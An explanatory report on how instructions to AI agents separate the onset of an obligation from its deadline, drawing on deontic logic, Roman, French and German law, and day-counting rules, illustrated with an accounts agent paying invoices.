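# Deadlines for AI agents: when an obligation arises and when it must be performed

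## The parts of an instruction with a deadline

An instruction with a deadline sets both the time when someone comes under a duty to act and the last moment when acting still counts as on time. Suppose a company tells an AI agent in its accounts department to pay each supplier invoice within 30 days of receipt. A human clerk would know that work on an invoice begins when it arrives and that the 30 days are an outer limit. But the instruction contains only one number and one event, so a reader who doesn't know the trade can misplace the start of the duty or miss that it has one. Law, the logic of obligation and software specification languages all keep the two times separate, in different ways.

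An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* contrasts the older pattern of one question and one answer with agents, which call tools, maintain state and act over long periods. In the accounts department, the tools might be a mailbox reader, a lookup in the supplier ledger and a function that submits a bank transfer. The model reads an email, calls the ledger lookup and uses the result to choose its next call.

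The model cannot run that loop alone, because it produces only text and another program has to make any transfer it requests. That program is the harness, the software around the model that starts it, passes it messages, runs its tool calls and stops it. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI company Hugging Face, distinguishes the harness from the scaffolding, which consists of the standing instructions, tool descriptions and output format that the model follows. If a duty lasts a month, the harness determines whether the model runs at all on day 29.

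### The timeline of one invoice

The company gives the agent its rule on 2 February. Invoice 17 arrives on 1 March, which counts as day 0.

| Date | Day | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | none | The company gives the rule | Norm |
| 1 March | 0 | Invoice 17 arrives | Trigger; onset of the obligation |
| 1 to 31 March | 0 to 30 | Payment is possible and on time | Performance window |
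| 31 March | 30 | Last timely day | Deadline |
| From 1 April | 31 onward | Any payment is late | Violation, if the agent has not paid |

The rule of 2 February is a norm, a standing rule that creates obligations when its trigger occurs. An obligation is a particular duty of a particular party, here the agent's duty to pay invoice 17. ("Duty" here means what the instruction requires of the agent, whether or not software can have legal duties.) If forty invoices arrive in March, the agent has one norm and forty obligations, each with its own deadline. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) makes this distinction in its model of rule-governed software agents. A norm in the model has three components: a triggering condition, a result to bring about, and a length of time in which to do it. The rule of 2 February therefore contains "30 days" but no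 date. The program computes the deadline for each obligation by adding the length of time to the moment of the trigger, which gives 31 March for invoice 17.

The trigger is the event or state of affairs that makes the norm create an obligation, and the onset is the moment the obligation begins. In the invoice example, both fall on 1 March, though a company could instead write a rule under which the duty begins on the first working day after receipt. The invoice's arrival also starts the 30-day period. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) gives a traffic rule with the same structure, under which drivers who enter a restricted zone at certain hours must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. Drivers owe nothing until they enter, and the time of entry also sets the payment deadline.

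The event that creates an obligation need not be the one that sets its deadline. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) use the example of a wedding cake in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*. The order obliges the baker to deliver the cake, and the wedding sets the deadline. The couple could order the cake a year or a week ahead, and the deadline would be the same. This is probably the clearest evidence that the onset of an obligation and its deadline are distinct parts of an instruction.

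The deadline is the last moment at which performance counts as on time. The performance window runs from the earliest moment at which performance counts, which for invoice 17 is the moment of receipt, to the deadline. In the legal sense, an obligation is due when the other party may demand performance. People blur this with the deadline when they talk about "due dates" in everyday speech.

An obligation is discharged, meaning it ends, when the party performs it. It is violated when the party doesn't perform it in the time allowed. Governatori and colleagues analyze an instruction almost identical to the one discussed here, "Customers must pay within 30 days, after receiving the invoice", and split it into three rules. Under the first, the duty to pay begins when the customer receives the invoice, with no end date. Under the second, payment discharges the duty. Under the third, a violation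 occurs if the duty still stands 31 days after receipt. If the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20, the duty holds from day 0 through day 20, is gone by day 21, and is never violated. If the customer doesn't pay, the violation occurs on day 31. In this analysis, the deadline doesn't start or end the duty, so a customer who misses it still has to pay.

Not every model treats performance as the end of an obligation. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reads a log of events and labels each obligation with its state. In its hospital example, a doctor must sign a patient's report within 12 hours of the patient's discharge. The patient leaves at 10:30 and the doctor signs at 12:30, ten hours early. A check after the deadline labels the obligation both "fulfilled"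 and "expired", where "expired" means only that the time has run out. The paper's definition and algorithm differ on late performance. Read literally, the definition counts an obligation as violated if the deadline has passed and the log contains no performance, so paying invoice 17 late, on day 40, would remove the violation. The algorithm also compares the time of performance with the deadline, so the violation remains. The algorithm's result is better, because a payment on day 40 is still late even though it settles the bill.

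The same words, "30 days", can limit an achievement obligation, a maintenance obligation or a permission. Paying an invoice is an achievement obligation, which the agent meets by bringing something about at least once before the deadline. Governatori and colleagues contrast this with a bank's rule that customers must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. This is a maintenance obligation, so the balance must stay positive throughout the period, and a customer who becomes overdrawn on day 20 breaks the rule that day. A shop that lets customers return goods within 30 days gives them a permission that expires, without imposing any duty on them.

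### Two notations

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It studies what follows from claims about what somebody must, may or must not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the case of a borrowed car: if you must return your friend's car by noon, then it is impermissible not to return it by noon. The basic device is an operator, "it is obligatory that", which turns a sentence into a new sentence. It resembles "it is necessary that", with one large difference. Whatever is necessary is true, whereas people leave obligatory things undone all the time, and the logic has to describe a broken duty without contradicting itself. The computer scientists Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, write an obligation with a deadline as

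$$O_a(\rho \le \delta)$$

where *a* is the agent, *ρ* is the result it must achieve (the supplier has the money for invoice 17) and *δ* is the condition before which it must achieve it (1 April has begun). The formula has a place for the deadline and none for the onset. The onset is the first moment at which the whole formula becomes true.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds at, before, after or within certain times. It treats the run of a system as a sequence of states and adds words such as "always", "until" and "before" to ordinary logic. van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, use it for search-and-rescue robots, which must report that they have surveyed a room before they move on to another. In the same notation the duty for invoice 17 becomes

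$$\Box(\textit{received} \rightarrow (\textit{paid}\ \text{before}\ \textit{april}))$$

where the box means "at every moment of the run" and *april* stands for the start of 1 April. There is no "ought" in this formula. It sorts complete runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. On 15 March, with the invoice unpaid, the deontic formula is already true, because the agent has the duty, while the run so far does not settle whether the temporal formula will turn out true or false. Engineers who check AI agents nonetheless work mostly with the temporal kind: *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents built on language models, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language in the field.

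### What goes wrong when onset and deadline merge

Suppose the agent files invoice 17 on 1 March with a reminder for 31 March, and acts as if it has no duty to pay until then. On 15 March the finance director asks which payments the company still has to make. The agent reports none, and she commits the cash elsewhere. On 31 March the agent opens the invoice and finds that the transfer needs a second signature from a manager who is on holiday. The agent has left itself one day to pay instead of a month. It has also failed to represent a state that Akaichi and colleagues define separately, in which the action has not happened and the deadline has not passed. Invoice 17 is in that state throughout March until the agent pays.

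Dignum and colleagues write that an obligation starts when "the deadline becomes active". They mean the moment the arrangement takes hold, for instance when the parties sign a contract, though the phrase could be misread as the day the deadline arrives. They explain that a duty that began only at its deadline would be close to useless, because an agent needs time to decide and time to bring the result about. In both of their formal definitions, an agent will inevitably violate an obligation whose deadline condition already holds.

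The opposite mistake is to pay before any invoice exists. On 20 February the agent finds that a supplier has billed 4,200 euros on the first of every month for a year, and it transfers that amount in advance. On 1 March invoice 17 arrives for 4,650 euros. In February the agent mistook a norm for an obligation. It had no duty to pay yet, and it guessed the amount.

Whether the February money counts toward the March duty depends on the rule. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, calls an obligation preemptive if a party can fulfil it before it is in force, and non-preemptive otherwise. His examples come from Australian rules. A telephone company must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days of receiving it. That duty is non-preemptive, because the company cannot acknowledge a complaint it does not yet have. Certain reports on cash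 movements must reach the authorities before the money moves, and he classes that duty as preemptive. "Within 30 days of receipt" is most naturally read as non-preemptive, since the invoice supplies the amount and the reference number. On that reading, the duty to pay the full 4,650 euros arises on 1 March. If the agent pays it, the supplier holds 4,200 euros too much until somebody notices. If the agent assumes that the February transfer covered it, the agent violates the duty on 1 April. On the other reading, the agent owes only a further 450 euros. A company that wants advance payments to count should write that into the rule. A payment on 2 March raises no such difficulty, because the duty has already arisen by then.

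If the company drops the number and tells the agent to pay each invoice eventually, the obligation still begins on 1 March but no longer has a deadline. A monitor, meaning a program outside the model that checks the agent's actions against a specification, would find on 1 April an unpaid invoice that the agent can still pay, and could find the same a year later. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of a seller who must hand over a receipt after the buyer pays. Without a time limit, she can always reply that she will do it later. Akaichi and colleagues define obligations so that one without a deadline never expires and is never violated. One of their hospital rules requires a doctor to share a treatment plan with the patient after the laboratory results are ready, but it sets no deadline, so no delay, however long, would count as a breach.

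The agent needs a date to count from as well as a number of days. "Pay each invoice within 30 days", without "of receipt", does not specify whether the 30 days for invoice 17 run from 1 March, when it was received, or from the date the supplier printed on it. If the supplier dated the invoice 24 February, the deadline is 31 March on the first reading and 26 March on the second, so an agent that pays on 30 March is either a day early or four days late.

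## When a duty exists and when it is due in law

Roman lawyers had separate names for the day a debt begins and the day the creditor can collect it. The jurist Ulpian, who wrote in the early third century, defined both in a passage that survives in the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. In the English translation that Université Grenoble Alpes hosts, *cedere diem* means to begin to owe a sum of money, and *venire diem* means that the day has come when the creditor can collect it. Lawyers still use the short forms *dies cedit* for the onset of an obligation and *dies venit* for the moment it becomes due.

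Ulpian applied the pair to outright, dated and conditional promises. Someone who promises 100 coins outright owes them at once, and the creditor can collect at once. Someone who promises them for 1 April also owes them at once, but the creditor has to wait until April to collect. Someone who promises them if a ship reaches port owes nothing while the ship is at sea. The day the debt arises and the day it can be collected differ only for the dated promise. The conditional promise is a little less clear-cut, because elsewhere in the same book Ulpian counts people with conditional claims among the creditors.

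### Conditions and terms

Modern civil codes call the uncertain event in such a promise a condition and the date a term. Under article 1304 of the French Civil Code (English translation from the Ministère de la Justice), an obligation is conditional if it depends on a future event that may or may not happen. Under article 1305, an obligation has a term if it already exists but the creditor cannot enforce it until a future event that is certain to happen, even if nobody knows when. A promise to pay when an elderly relative dies therefore has a term, while a promise to pay when she remarries is conditional.

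Under article 1185 of the original French civil code of 1804, which Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces, a term delays the performance of an undertaking but does not suspend the undertaking itself. The article *Le terme indéterminé* (2022) gives the usual definition in Quebec, under which a condition affects whether an obligation arises and a term affects only when it can be enforced.

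If the condition fails, French law treats the obligation as never having existed. The obligation normally becomes unconditional when the condition is met, but article 1304-6 lets the parties backdate the effect to the day of the contract. If they do so in a January contract and the condition is met in March, the debt counts as having existed since January, and a log that correctly showed no debt in February is now wrong for that month.

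Receipt of an invoice could be either a condition or a term. It is uncertain, because a supplier may never send one. But if the supplier has delivered the goods, both sides probably expect the company to pay for them, and the invoice only determines when. On that reading, receipt is a term, and the company still has a debt if no invoice ever comes. Article 1305-1 allows a court to set the time if the parties have not agreed on one. Under the company's rule for its agent, however, receipt is a condition, because it creates the agent's duty and may never happen.

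French law also limits a debtor's control over when its debt arises. Article 1304-2 voids a promise to pay that depends only on the debtor's will ("if I feel like it"). Under article 1304-3, a suspensive condition counts as met if the party who would benefit from its failure has obstructed it. If a contract did make receipt of an invoice a condition of the debt, a company that set its mail filter to reject the supplier's invoices would still owe the money.

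### Four moments in German law

The German Civil Code distinguishes four moments where Ulpian had two. Suppose the company buys office equipment and takes delivery on 10 February, and invoice 17 follows on 1 March. The company's debt exists from 10 February, because under section 311, in LawEuro's *Division 3. Contractual obligations*, a contract is what normally creates an obligation by agreement. (The agent's own duty still begins on 1 March.)

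Section 271 deals with the next two moments, when the debtor may perform and when the creditor may demand performance. A commentary digitised by EconBiz prints the text. If neither the agreement nor the circumstances set a time, the creditor may demand performance at once and the debtor may perform at once. If the parties have set a time, then in case of doubt the creditor may not demand performance earlier, but the debtor may perform earlier. According to the commentary, the rule is dispositive, meaning the parties can agree otherwise.

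The fourth moment is default, the legal state in which a late debtor must also compensate the creditor for harm from the delay. A debt can be due for weeks without default. According to a judgment that Universität Trier reproduces, a debtor goes into default under section 286 by failing to pay after a warning, which the creditor must give after the debt has become due. The creditor doesn't need to give a warning if a contract, statute or judgment fixes a calendar date for performance. A date that the creditor alone has chosen is generally not enough, so a supplier's invoice marked "payable by 15 March" does not by itself put the company in default on 16 March.

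For invoice 17 the four moments depend on whether the contract itself contains the 30 days.

| Moment | Contract gives 30 days from receipt | Contract gives no time |
|---|---|---|
| The debt exists | 10 February | 10 February |
| The company may pay | From 10 February | From 10 February |
| The supplier may demand payment | From 1 April | From 10 February |
| Default without a warning | 1 April | 1 April |
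| Default after a warning | No earlier than 1 April | The day of the warning, for example 5 March |

The two entries for default without a warning have different legal grounds. If the contract sets the 30-day period, section 286(2) makes a warning unnecessary, because the last day can be worked out from the calendar once the invoice has arrived. This rule was narrower in the 1896 text in the Reichsgesetzblatt, the imperial law gazette, where a period that ran from an event removed the need for a warning only if the event was a notice of termination. If the contract sets no time for payment, a business goes into default under section 286(3) no later than 30 days after the debt is due and the invoice has arrived.

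A 30-day payment term in a contract postpones the supplier's right to demand payment, whereas the 30 days in section 286(3) postpone only the automatic default, and the supplier may demand the money throughout. An agent that finds "30 days" in its notes and ignores a warning on 5 March is right if the period comes from the contract, but costs its company money if it comes from section 286(3).

The table also shows that when the contract gives 30 days, the deadline is the end of 31 March and the debt becomes due as 1 April begins. Both fall at the same midnight, so confusing the deadline with the due date does little harm. Where the contract gives no time, however, the debt is due from the start and has no agreed deadline.

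German law also limits how long parties can put off the due date. According to slides from Universität Bonn (2015), a payment period in standard business terms risks being unreasonably long if it exceeds 30 days, compared with 60 days under section 271a.

### Paying after onset and before the due date

During March the company owes money that nobody can yet demand from it. The debt still has legal effects, the most obvious being that an early payment discharges it, as when the agent transfers 4,650 euros on 5 March. If the finance director wants the money back on 12 March because it was not due until April, the company cannot recover it under French law, since article 1305-2 does not allow debtors to reclaim what they paid before the due date.

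Suppose instead that the contract entitles the supplier to the money only if the equipment passes a safety test on 20 March. The agent again pays on 5 March, and the director again asks for the money back on 12 March. This time she can recover it, because article 1304-5 lets a debtor recover a payment as long as the suspensive condition is unfulfilled. The two cases differ only in whether the debt already existed.

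The period before a debt is due normally exists for the debtor's benefit, so the debtor can give it up by paying early. In a passage of the Digest that Université Grenoble Alpes also hosts, the jurist Gaius applied this reasoning to people who had lost a lawsuit. They had a period in which to pay before the winner could begin execution, and they could pay before it ended because the law had set it for their benefit. Article 1305-3 of the French code makes the same presumption, but the contract or the circumstances can override it. A lender who earns interest until the repayment date also benefits from the period, so a borrower's agent cannot assume that it may repay a loan as soon as the account holds enough cash.

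Early delivery of goods also has a practical limit, because a creditor cannot be ready to accept performance at all hours (Schwab 2004). If nobody has fixed a time and the debtor arrives unannounced, a creditor who happens to be out is not at fault under section 299 of the German code.

Whether a claim exists yet also determines when it passes to a buyer. Suppose that on 10 March the supplier sells a finance company its claim on invoice 17 and its claims from any orders it wins in the summer. Under article 1323 the claim on invoice 17 passes that day, although it is not due until April. Each summer claim passes only when it comes into existence. If the supplier collapses in April, the finance company holds the claim on invoice 17 but none of the summer claims. The sale can also change whom the agent must pay. Under article 1324 the finance company can rely on the sale against the agent's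 company once someone has notified that company of it, so after a notice in mid-March the supplier's old account may no longer be the right one to pay.

If the company becomes insolvent on 15 March, the supplier can join the other creditors without waiting for April. Section 41 of the German Insolvency Code treats debts that are not yet due as due, and discounts those that bear no interest. The discount reflects Ulpian's point in the Digest that someone who pays late pays less than he owes, because money later is worth less than money now.

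The difference also matters when a debtor has several debts to the same creditor. Suppose the company also owes the supplier 4,650 euros on invoice 12, which has been overdue since February. On 10 March the agent sends 4,650 euros, meaning to pay invoice 17, but leaves out the reference. When a payment has no reference, Article 1342-10 allocates it to overdue debts first, so the money pays invoice 12. The agent's records show invoice 17 as paid, but it is still unpaid and is overdue on 1 April.

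A debt's due date can change without changing when the debt began. Under article 1305-4, a debtor who fails to provide the security it promised loses the benefit of the term, so the creditor can demand payment immediately. Article 1343-5 allows a court to defer payment for up to two years. If a record stores only one date for each debt, either change overwrites that date, and the record no longer shows when the debt began.

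### Counting the days

Suppose an invoice arrives at 15:20 on Friday 4 December 2026, under a contract that gives the company 30 days from receipt. Section 187 of the German code, in LawEuro's *Division 4. Periods of time and fixed dates*, excludes the day of an event from a period that the event starts. Day 1 is therefore Saturday 5 December, and day 30 is Sunday 3 January 2027. Under section 188, a period of days ends when its last day ends.

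If the last day for an act of performance falls on a Saturday, a Sunday or a public holiday, section 193 moves the deadline to the next working day, here Monday 4 January. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über den Fristablauf am Sonnabend*, a bill from all the parliamentary groups, added Saturdays to the section in 1965.

The company can therefore pay until midnight on Monday, and is late from Tuesday 5 January. A program that adds 30 times 24 hours to the time of arrival would put the deadline at 15:20 on Sunday, 32 hours and 40 minutes too early. This error is harmless for a debtor, but a monitor that made it would report a punctual payment as a violation. An agent that skipped every weekend and holiday would make a more serious error, putting the deadline at Tuesday 19 January, fifteen days too late. Christmas and New Year's Day count when they fall inside the period,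 and the deadline moves only if the last day falls on a weekend or holiday. *§ 161 Berechnung von Fristen*, an instruction for German bailiffs, states this rule for bills of exchange and cheques.

The wording of the contract can shift the count by a day. If the 30 days run from the beginning of 4 December, and not from an event during that day, section 187 includes 4 December and day 30 is Saturday 2 January. The shift does not change the deadline here, because the weekend rule moves it to Monday 4 January either way. For a maintenance obligation, the shift does seem to matter. Section 193 covers declarations and acts of performance, so a customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days does not need extra days when the thirtieth is a Sunday, and probably does not get them.

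Public holidays make the deadline depend on the place of performance. If the invoice arrives on Monday 7 December, day 30 is Wednesday 6 January, which is a public holiday in Bavaria but not in Berlin. Section 193 refers to holidays at the place of performance. For a debt of money, that place is the debtor's seat, according to the reading of the code in a Federal Court of Justice case of 5 October 2016 (reproduced in Omnilex, 2016). A company in Munich would then have until Thursday 7 January and a company in Berlin until Wednesday, so the agent needs to know the debtor's seat as well as the invoice date.

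Other countries share the basic method but differ on Saturdays. Article 78 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911 on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, extends a period whose last day falls on a Sunday or an official holiday. A note to the article adds Saturdays, but only for periods set by federal law or by authorities acting under it. On that wording, a period in a private contract that ends on an ordinary Saturday is not extended. The Austrian provision, in JUSLINE's *§ 903 ABGB*, also names Sundays and holidays but not Saturdays. However, JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1991/3/12 5Ob100/90* (1991) collects land-register cases in which Austria's Supreme Court extended periods ending on a Saturday under a European convention on time limits.

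In the United States, Rule 6(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives the same result as German law for the invoice of 4 December. It excludes the day of the event, counts weekends within the period, and moves the deadline to the next ordinary day if the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday. EU Regulation 1182/71 does the same. But the American rule covers court rules, court orders and statutes that don't specify a counting method, and the regulation covers acts of the EU institutions, so neither governs a private invoice unless the parties or another law adopts it. Section 186 applies the German rules to contracts as well as to statutes and court orders.

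The American and European rules also differ on periods that run backwards, such as "at least 14 days before the hearing". If the last day falls on a Sunday, the count continues backwards under Rule 6(a), normally to the Friday before. The regulation's weekend extension does not apply to backward periods. Under Rule 6(a), the last day ends at midnight in the court's time zone for electronic filing, and when the clerk's office is scheduled to close for other filing.

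These counting rules do not settle which event has to happen by the deadline. One argument in the German case of 2016 is that a debtor pays on time by giving the bank the transfer order before the period ends, with enough money in the account. On this view, the creditor bears the risk that the money arrives late, but the debtor still bears the risk that it gets lost. In 2008, in a dispute between 01051 Telecom and Deutsche Telekom, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a stricter view for payments between businesses. To avoid interest for late payment, the debtor must ensure that the money is in the creditor's account by the deadline. If an agent orders a transfer at 23:00 on Monday 4 January and the money arrives on Tuesday, the payment is on time under the first view and late under the second.

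### What the rules assume about the debtor

All of these rules assume a debtor who is present for the whole period, can notice that an invoice has arrived, knows the date and the local holidays, and still remembers the debt a month later. They assume that a debtor who receives a warning on 5 March can act on it that day, and the freedom to pay early is useful only to a debtor who can act before the last day. They also assume that somebody is answerable for a delay. Under the German text of 1896, a debtor was not in default while a circumstance for which the debtor was not responsible prevented performance, so inability to pay on time was an exception that needed a cause. A company with an accounts department fits this description well enough, but an AI agent that runs only when its harness starts it may not.

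## How deontic logic defines an obligation with a deadline

Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, calls the time at which an obligation holds its validity time and the time its content is about its reference time. For example, on 10 March invoice 17 is still unpaid, and the agent has a duty to do something by 31 March. The validity time is 10 March and the reference time is the rest of the month. Lindström and Rabinowicz had drawn the same distinction for statements about knowledge, and Broersen believes that ignoring it causes a lot of confusion. He concentrates on obligations that hold now and concern the future, because an agent deciding what to do cannot change the past.

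The onset of an obligation is the first moment of its validity time, and its deadline is the last moment of its reference time. A company told in March "you now have to pay by 1 June" has a duty in March, and 1 June is the end of the reference time. If it is told instead "on 1 June you will have to pay", it has no duty until June, because that date starts the validity time.

### Why an achievement obligation needs a deadline

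Broersen argues that an achievement obligation without a deadline is close to meaningless. Suppose a man has a duty to stop smoking at some time in the future. Logicians write "at some time in the future, *p*" as *Fp*, so his duty would be *OFp*, which means "it is obligatory that eventually *p*". He can always say he will stop later, like the seller with no time limit for handing over a receipt, so he never breaks the duty. Broersen expects most deontic logicians to agree that an obligation nobody can violate is no obligation at all. So an achievement obligation needs a condition at which failure counts as a violation, and the deadline supplies it.

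The condition doesn't have to be a date. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, but the puzzle doesn't say when. Broersen adds a condition, "too late", which becomes true after some unknown number of steps. He admits that the original sentence contains no such condition, but argues that it makes no sense as an achievement obligation without one. This seems right for most everyday duties, since a request to help someone move house, for example, doesn't stay open indefinitely.

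There is a good objection, which Broersen raises himself. A borrower who must return a library book "some day" can violate that duty by burning the book, because after the fire he can never return it. So at least some undated duties can be violated. (Broersen wonders in a footnote what follows if the borrower can reproduce exactly the same book, and concludes that in that case the burning was not irrevocable.)

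Broersen replies first that some results can't be made impossible in this way, since it is hard to see how a smoker could destroy the possibility of ever stopping. Second, if burning the book were the only way to break the library duty, the duty would amount to "do not destroy the book". A borrower who kept the book on a shelf for forty years would then have done nothing wrong, so this is a contrived reading of a duty to return it. He suggests treating the duty to keep a result possible as a separate duty, which a logic can include or leave out.

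An obligation without a deadline still has some force. If an agent must pay invoice 17 but has no deadline, it can leave the invoice in a folder without violating the obligation. It does violate the obligation if it deletes the only record of whom the company owes, because it can then no longer pay.

Broersen also allows requirements without deadlines when they apply to an agent's design. A designer may require that an agent divide its attention fairly among its goals over time, and a bad design can violate that requirement. But the running agent normally cannot choose its own design, so the requirement gives it nothing to decide. Similarly, it can be sensible to require payment software to ensure that "every invoice is eventually paid", even though this would be a poor instruction to the agent that uses the software.

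### The simple definition

Dignum and colleagues define the formula from the report's opening timeline, $O_a(\rho \le \delta)$, in branching time, where each moment can have several possible next moments. These possibilities form a tree, and a future is one complete path through it. On one path from 10 March, the agent pays on 12 March; on another, it pays on 30 March; on others, it never pays.

The definition needs a way to mark failure, so the logicians add a statement $\mathit{Viol}(a)$, which is true at the moments when agent *a* is in violation. They then define obligation in terms of this statement, an approach that goes back to Alan Ross Anderson's work of 1958.

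They also need to express that the agent itself brings about the result. They write $E_a\rho$ for "*a* sees to it that *ρ*", and assume that if $E_a\rho$ holds at one moment, *ρ* holds at the next. They give the example of someone who must write the introduction to a paper but puts it off until a co-author writes it. If the duty is personal, the co-author's work doesn't fulfil it. Likewise, if the finance director pays invoice 17 herself on 20 March, the supplier has its money but $E_a\rho$ has never been true, so the agent will be in violation on 1 April. A company that cares only whether the supplier gets paid should drop the operator and write "the supplier has the money".

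With these parts, $O_a(\rho \le \delta)$ holds at the present moment if the following is true of every future $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ that starts there, and of every moment $\sigma_j$ on it:

$$\big(\sigma_j \models \delta \ \text{ and } \ \sigma_i \models \neg E_a\rho \ \text{ for all } i<j\big) \ \Rightarrow\ \sigma_j \models \mathit{Viol}(a)$$

The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true at the moment on its left. Under the definition, the agent is in violation whenever the deadline condition holds and the agent has not yet achieved the result. For invoice 17, *δ* is "1 April has begun". Any future in which the agent pays in March satisfies the definition, but a future in which it doesn't pay in March must contain a violation on 1 April. If even one future in the tree has neither, the agent has no duty to pay by the deadline.

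The definition is short and easy to check, but it implies duties that nobody has imposed. An example is the agent that pays a supplier in February, before any invoice exists, if we assume that its world has three states and a single future.

| State | What the agent does | Has 1 April begun? | Is the agent in violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Orders the transfer | No | No |
| 21 February | Nothing (the supplier has the money) | No | No |
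| 1 April | Nothing | Yes | No |

The definition requires a violation only where 1 April begins and the agent has not paid. That never happens here, so the formula is true on 20 February. Under the definition, the agent therefore has a duty to pay by the end of March simply because it is going to pay. Dignum and colleagues see this as a general fault, since it implies that an agent has a duty to achieve anything it will achieve.

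The fault appears only when payment is settled, meaning that payment happens in every future. If we add a fourth state in which the agent keeps the money, 1 April begins, and there is no violation, the formula becomes false on 20 February, as it should. But settled actions are common in software. If the agent has queued a transfer that nobody can cancel, the simple definition makes the transfer obligatory.

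### The causal definition

Dignum and colleagues trace the fault to a missing causal link. In the simple definition, failure leads to a violation, but a violation need not come from a failure. Their second definition, which they call causal, tries to supply the other half. $O_a(\rho \le \delta)$ now holds if every future meets three requirements:

- *δ* is false now and becomes true at some later moment.
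- There is no violation before *δ* first becomes true.
- Either the agent achieves *ρ* before *δ* and no violation ever follows, or it does not achieve *ρ* in time and is in violation from *δ* onwards, permanently.

The simple and causal definitions differ if there is a future in which the agent pays invoice 17 on 12 March and is still in violation on 1 April. The simple definition has no requirement for futures in which the agent pays, so the duty to pay can still hold. Under the causal definition, the duty cannot hold, because a violation that follows timely payment depends on something other than a failure to pay on time.

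However, the repair doesn't remove the duty in the three-state example. In the example's only future, 1 April arrives, no violation comes before it, the agent pays in time, and no violation follows. That future meets all three requirements, so on 20 February the agent still has a duty to pay. The causal definition connects failures and violations within each future, but it doesn't require any future to contain a failure.

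The causal definition also has a drawback that the simple definition avoids. It requires the deadline condition to come true in every future, which is harmless for 1 April but not for events that people can cancel. If a baker has agreed to deliver a cake before a wedding, the baker has no duty under the causal definition if the couple might call the wedding off, even if they probably won't. The simple definition handles this case correctly because it requires a violation only in futures where the wedding takes place and the baker hasn't delivered the cake. The causal definition therefore works for what French law calls a term, an event that is certain to happen, but fails for a condition, which is uncertain.

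In the extreme case, the deadline is impossible, as when a manager tells the agent to pay "by midnight on 31 April". Dignum and colleagues distinguish three ways to treat such an instruction. Under the causal definition, the agent has no duty. Under the simple definition, it has a duty that is empty because nobody can violate it. The third reading is that the manager stated the deadline badly and the agent still has to pay at some time. This is probably closest to what the manager meant, but it leaves a duty with no date, which has the weakness Broersen describes. An agent that notices the impossible date would do better to ask the manager about it.

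The causal definition also ends the duty at the deadline. On 1 April the formula for invoice 17 is false whether or not the agent has paid, although the supplier still wants its money. (Whether a duty should survive its deadline is a separate question, which comes later.)

Using a single violation statement per agent causes the most serious problem for ordinary office work. Suppose invoices 17 and 18 both arrive on 1 March, and in one possible future the agent pays invoice 17 but forgets invoice 18. If the agent has a duty to pay invoice 17, that future must contain no violation, because the agent paid it. If the agent has a duty to pay invoice 18, the same future must contain a violation on 1 April, because the agent did not pay it. These conditions contradict each other, so the agent cannot have both duties. Permanent violations add a further problem, because an agent that has missed any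 deadline is in violation for ever and, under the second requirement, can have no new obligations.

Dignum and colleagues recognise that the violation should belong to a particular obligation, and consider giving each obligation a unique identifier. That would separate the two invoices, but it would also remove logical connections that people want to keep. In their example, someone has to pay a conference fee and is then forbidden, because of budget cuts, to pay for any conference. With separate identifiers, the two norms no longer contradict each other in the logic, though the person can't comply with both. They also consider violations that carry the same details as the obligation (who, what and by when), but developing a theory of violations then raises the same questions as developing a theory of obligations.

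*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) reworks the definition so that each violation belongs to a norm, but finds that an agent still can't have two obligations with different deadlines at the same time. An accounts department needs to have such obligations. Under the 30-day rule, it must pay invoice 17 of 1 March by 31 March, and an invoice that arrives on 10 March by 9 April. Both duties come from one norm, so missing the first deadline would violate the norm before the second deadline. The violation therefore has to belong to the single obligation, even though this loses some logical connections.

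### The strategic definition

Broersen asks what the agent can bring about instead of what happens in every future. He uses alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which several agents choose at each moment and their choices together determine the next state. A strategy specifies an agent's choice in every state. An agent can ensure a result if it has a strategy that leads to that result whatever the other agents do.

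He writes the obligation of a group of agents *A* as $O_A(\rho \le \delta : \xi)$, where *ξ* is a penalty or some other condition that is bad for the group. It holds if *A* has no strategy that ensures all of the following:

- *δ* eventually occurs.
- *ρ* has not occurred by the time *δ* first occurs.
- *ξ* is false at that moment.

In other words, the group has no sure way to reach *δ* without *ρ* and still escape the penalty. Broersen's main example is the Dutch traffic rule that drivers must signal before they turn off. Here *ρ* is signalling, *δ* is turning, and *ξ* is being open to a fine.

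A driver who goes straight on for the whole journey never signals and never breaks the rule. The rule fixes only the order of two actions, if the driver performs the second at all, and sets no time limit for signalling. Broersen therefore calls it a temporal order obligation. It becomes a deadline obligation only when the agent cannot keep *δ* from ever happening. Broersen describes this as a lack of control over *δ*, although the agent may still be able to bring *δ* about. The clearest case is a date, which arrives after a fixed number of steps whatever anyone does.

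The distinction matters for instructions that use an event as a deadline. "Pay invoice 17 before you close the March books" is an ordering rule if the agent controls when the books close, because it can comply for years by leaving the books open and the invoice unpaid. If a scheduled program closes the books at midnight on 31 March and the agent can't stop it, the instruction sets a deadline. If the agent later gets a tool for rescheduling that program, the instruction becomes an ordering rule again, even though its wording hasn't changed.

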